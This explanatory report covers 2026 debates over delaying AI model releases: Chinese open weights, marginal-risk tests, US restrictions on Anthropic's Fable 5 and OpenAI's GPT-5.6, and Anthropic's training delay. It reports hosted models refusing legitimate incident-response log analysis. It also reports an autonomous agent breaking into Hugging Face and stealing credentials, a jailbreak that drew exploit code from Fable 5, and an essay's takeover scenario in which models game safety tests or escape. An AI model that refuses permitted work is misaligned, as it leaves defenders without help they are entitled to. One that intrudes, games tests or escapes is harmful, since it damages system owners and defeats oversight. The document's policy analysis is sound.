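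Any delay in Chinese releases would also affect people elsewhere who build on them. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but the figure shows that these models are popular with developers who can choose freely.

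In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses in India that use DeepSeek or Qwen face uncertainty about future releases and whether they may run the models on servers outside China.

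These users would keep the models they already have. Published weights cannot be recalled, which makes them dangerous in an attacker's hands but also protects a hospital or ministry from losing its model because of a foreign government's decision. Users of hosted models can lose access this way. After the June order, President Macron of France warned that the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next".

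Weights that have already been released give foreign users only limited independence. If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign defenders would have to counter newer attacks with an ageing model. Lawfare also compares open weights with the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once sold to poorer countries. In both cases, a cheap or free component can make the buyer dependent on the rest of the supplier's technology.

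### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering American companies antitrust protection in exchange for more open releases. Leading US laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they can cooperate against security threats, such as distillation and theft, without breaking competition law. Under the plan, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

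The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its platform in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The proposal also describes security risks in the Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that common jailbreaks got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Some of that difference would disappear if the American weights were published, because people could then fine-tune the refusals away.

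A schedule would also give defenders a deadline, much as Project Zero gives vendors one. The risk evaluation makes that deadline less certain, because release depends on the model passing. A laboratory could reduce this uncertainty by announcing the earliest possible release date and testing the model well before it.

According to the proposal itself, the acceptable range is narrow, because the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they give away the laboratories' secrets. The first two requirements conflict most directly over cyber capabilities. A model slightly better than GLM-5.3 at general work would probably be about as good at building exploits, unless the developer left that skill out. The plan also binds only companies that want the safe harbour, so it could not delay a release by Z.ai or by an American company that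 sees no benefit in taking part.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploads. The agent then stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

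The company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. They first gave the log to hosted models, but guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. During this analysis, the log and the stolen credentials it mentioned stayed within the company.

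This is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no provider can block. Hugging Face recommends that organisations choose and test such a model before an emergency, but says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A provider could solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted defenders try to do. That would not help a company that is unwilling or legally unable to send sensitive data to a provider.

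OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. Delaying the publication of weights does not prevent this kind of accident, in which a closed model causes harm before or without any public release.

One incident also cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. The attacks in 14 countries that CrowdStrike linked to DeepSeek's model are evidence that open weights help attackers too, and neither case shows what would have happened without the open model. Hugging Face's experience does suggest that a defender's model can be a few months behind the best. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work, although it was about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks. A rule that delayed only the strongest open models by some months would have left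 Hugging Face with a usable one, but a general ban would not have.

Security is only part of the case for openness. With open weights, businesses and public bodies can keep private data on their own machines and adapt a model to their needs. Researchers can examine and alter the model in ways a hosted service does not allow. Any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute notes that this competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Microsoft made the same case for competition and users' control over their technology in its July open letter. Delaying the newest model's release postpones these benefits for that model, but people can still get them from older open models.

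### Measuring what a release adds

A regulator who wants to hold back only dangerous releases needs a way to identify them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and other existing tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the test in six steps:

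1. Specify who would cause harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much risk publishing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, email filters look for phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so an open model that writes phishing messages may add little risk. An image model that people can fine-tune to make fake intimate pictures of a particular person creates a newer problem, and existing defences may be inadequate. Under the test, critics can't blame open models for harm that would happen anyway. Developers must also show evidence, which most evaluations still don't do systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

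How much a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. It added no new ability compared with Claude Mythos 5, but most attackers could not use Mythos 5. Kapoor and colleagues write that an evaluator can also compare an open release with a hosted release of the same model, taking into account how well the hosted model's safeguards work.

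The test has a more serious weakness when it is applied repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises expected harm by no more than 10% above the level that existing models make possible. Eight releases in a row could each raise it by 9% and pass, but together they would roughly double expected harm. The baseline shifted in this way on a small scale when OpenAI compared each version of GPT-2 only with the version before it. Two competing developers can even take turns, each citing the other's last model as proof that its own adds little.

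A regulator could instead compare every release with the models available on a fixed date. Then the second release in the example would fail, because the two releases together raise expected harm by nearly 19%. But this rule would be too strict once a foreign developer had published an equally capable model, because it would keep blocking domestic releases that hardly change what attackers can do.

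The marginal comparison helps a regulator decide whether blocking a particular release would prevent any harm. The comparison with a fixed date shows how much attackers' abilities have grown in total, and so how much stronger defences need to be, even if no single release was worth blocking.

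## US government delays of finished models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to influence when American companies released finished models. Within a month it set out a voluntary framework for early access, issued an order that made Anthropic switch off two models, and asked OpenAI to restrict a launch. All the models were hosted, so the companies could withdraw them or limit their use within hours.

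### A voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order has the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models". It gave officials 60 days to design a framework in which a developer could let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got access. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

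Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days instead of 30.

The shorter period leaves little time for repairs. Under Commey's formula, with the rates in the earlier example, defenders have a 17% chance of finishing in time with a 30-day head start and a 36% chance with 90 days. Trusted partners would get additional time before the public release, but the order does not specify how much. The tests that determine which models the order covers are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat all developers alike.

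### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The next day Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

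The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone three days after Fable 5's public release.

The letter did not explain the security concern. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

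*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases in the industry.

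Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, attackers could already do everything in the report with other models, so the order kept none of it from them.

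The US Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

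Lawyers questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

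Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

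The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil the model, as Anthropic itself has complained. In response, the Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can do this with much work, yet the rule on releases to foreigners exempts object code.

Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use cyberattack tools. This would be a reason to block those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted existing law covered it.

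In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's version of the government's case. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That reasoning is easier to accept for a suspension of a few days than for several weeks.

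A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored access but did not settle what the law allows.

### OpenAI restricts a launch on request

On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer". In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, Stan (2026) traces the request to talks with the two White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

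OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 approved organisations, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it accepted the restriction as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but does not want this to become the normal process. Quartz (2026) reports that the public launch began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

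| Measure | Could the developer refuse? | Who had access in the meantime | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in the June order | Yes | The government | Up to 30 days before other partners |
| Request to OpenAI | Yes, in law | About 20 approved organisations | 13 days |
| Licence requirement for Anthropic | No | No customers until 26 June, then selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | 18 days |

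OpenAI may have had less choice than the table suggests. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and Commerce had shut down Anthropic's best models less than two weeks earlier. If Sacks's account is correct, that order had also begun as a request, which Anthropic refused, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

### What companies and agencies did with the time

Anthropic spent part of the 18 days training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic expects people to find other techniques. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see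 why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

The dispute also led Anthropic to start work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale has four criteria:

1. How far the bypass takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
2. How many different attack tasks it works for.
3. How little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack.
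4. How easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. The two sides had no agreed standard on 12 June, so such a scale might have shortened or prevented the argument. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to warn officials quickly about serious bypasses.

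OpenAI had already done much of its safety testing before the preview, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours of searching for ways around the safeguards. It planned to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse without hindering legitimate work. The Indian Express reports that the administration approved the launch after additional testing and meetings, but no test results accompanied the news. It is also unclear what the roughly 20 partners fixed during their early access, which lasted about as long as Z.ai's two-week wait.

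The executive order also told the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, meant to outlast any one delay. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Government agencies, software developers and operators of critical infrastructure are supposed to use it to avoid scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which to fix first.

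In August CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, introduced software that checks incoming vulnerability reports and removes duplicates before they enter the agency's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Duplicates had also inflated Anthropic's totals, but the larger backlog there was in writing patches. Better sorting can only help maintainers decide which vulnerabilities to patch first.

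The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations prioritise their patching. The White House announcement did not include the number of flaws fixed, and CISA's August announcement described the tool but not any results.

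### Anthropic delays its own training

By autumn, companies were also holding back voluntarily. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks.

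The government kept finished models from users in June, whereas Anthropic later postponed training a new one. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

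Anthropic wants to use the time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

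Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company's classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research that makes later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

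Outsiders can do little to check a delay like this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic told investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something, but it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The June restrictions, by contrast, had public start and end dates.

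### Who chooses, and who loses access

On the day the preview opened, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral. But someone has to pick the customers for any limited release, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. A government might be better than a company at reaching defenders who are not attractive customers. The June executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which were mostly absent from Glasswing at first.

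A government can also use its control over access to reward or punish developers. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when the government issued the June order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This does not prove a political motive, but the government had not published a standard that could have ruled one out.

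*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that Washington uses emergency controls and private pressure because it lacks a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants Congress to define that power in law, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

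Defenders abroad had the strongest complaint. The Spectator's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) describes a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin all losing access, as if each were equally dangerous. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went only to US organisations, and a week after the controls ended, Glasswing's foreign partners still couldn't use it. This can hurt Americans too, because they use software that people in other countries maintain. The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of them to fix the safeguards.

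In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis replies to Europeans who saw the order as a "kill switch" aimed at them. He thinks it may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a security concern, but not a deliberate move against allies. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans also lost access, but the dependence that President Macron warned about exists regardless of the motive.

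Developers worry about losing ground to rivals. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a six-week pause in training uses up 12% to 23% of that lead. A delayed release costs sales, but the developer can continue its research. Even so, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

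American competitors can benefit sooner from a delay than Chinese ones. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 to the public around the time GPT-5.6 came out, and the request to OpenAI did not bind other companies. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage against American competitors but not foreign ones. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day its training delay was announced, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay did not alarm investors.

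Others suspect that large companies gain from restrictions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection to the legislation Amodei proposes from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam argues that rules for companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write them and keep newcomers out. He also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to who would control the regulators. But rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would spare most start-ups, and the June restrictions cost the two leading laboratories money. His objection is stronger for a start-up that later reaches the threshold. Limited previews can also favour established customers, since the 20 or so organisations that previewed GPT-5.6 had it 13 days before their competitors.

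### The gap between internal and public models

When a company delays a release, its own staff usually keep using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from around the end of June, argues that this makes delays more dangerous than they appear. It recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

The essay is mainly about how an AI system with harmful goals could take control, or a small group of people could use AI to seize power. It describes a cycle in which a company uses its newest model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new model. That model either is able and willing to take over or is used to build the next one. Even if a takeover happened only after a public release, the earlier model would already have shaped the released model's goals, so a safety check just before release could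 come too late.

The check would also be unlikely to stop a system capable of taking over. Such a system might behave well during testing to pass, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. It might escape, or somebody might steal its weights. The company would face strong pressure to release an extremely useful product before its competitors did.

Delaying a public release also delays its benefits. A release shows people outside the company what the newest model can do, which gives governments and citizens a better chance to react before the next one. More people share the power the model provides. Outside researchers can study its safety, and others can use it to improve public reasoning and cooperation. The essay's footnotes suggest that a limited release to partners, such as Project Glasswing, provides few of these benefits.

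Preventing misuse is still the main reason to delay a model. According to the essay, holding back a dangerous model probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but the effect over one to five years is unclear because wide access also lets more defenders prepare. If companies consistently kept public models well behind their internal ones, defenders with early access might keep a large advantage. But this would be expensive, take great discipline, and increase the risk of the sudden jump in public capabilities described earlier. The essay adds that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in computing, but that a hosted model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

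Releasing a model also helps other developers, who can use it for their own research or distil it. This speeds up AI development and shortens the leader's advantage. The essay calls this perhaps the strongest argument against its own position, but its guess is that the benefits of release are still greater. It also acknowledges that delaying releases might be a first step towards slowing development itself, and argues that advocates should say so openly in that case.

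Its concern also applies to laws that regulate only a model's release. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they publicly release a frontier model. If this requirement delays the release while internal work continues, the gap between internal and public models grows.

The June restrictions on their own widened the gap by only two or three weeks. Anthropic's earlier decision about Mythos had a much larger effect. The company began using an early version internally on 24 February, and the public first got a model of that class, Fable 5, 105 days later. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, the same 105-day delay would leave the public about twice as far behind.

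The July intrusion at Hugging Face, partly carried out by an unreleased OpenAI model, supports the essay's emphasis on internal use. The essay makes a weaker case that defenders should accept more misuse now for a later benefit that is hard to measure. It judged that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and should have been released soon after training. But a model can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found with the same model.

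By the essay's standard, Anthropic's November measures have mixed effects. The pause in general releases widens the gap, while the later start to pretraining and the limits on internal use narrow it. The essay proposes publicly releasing models that can automate most AI research before using them to build their successors, and the 14-day wait is a small step towards that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and seek an international agreement.
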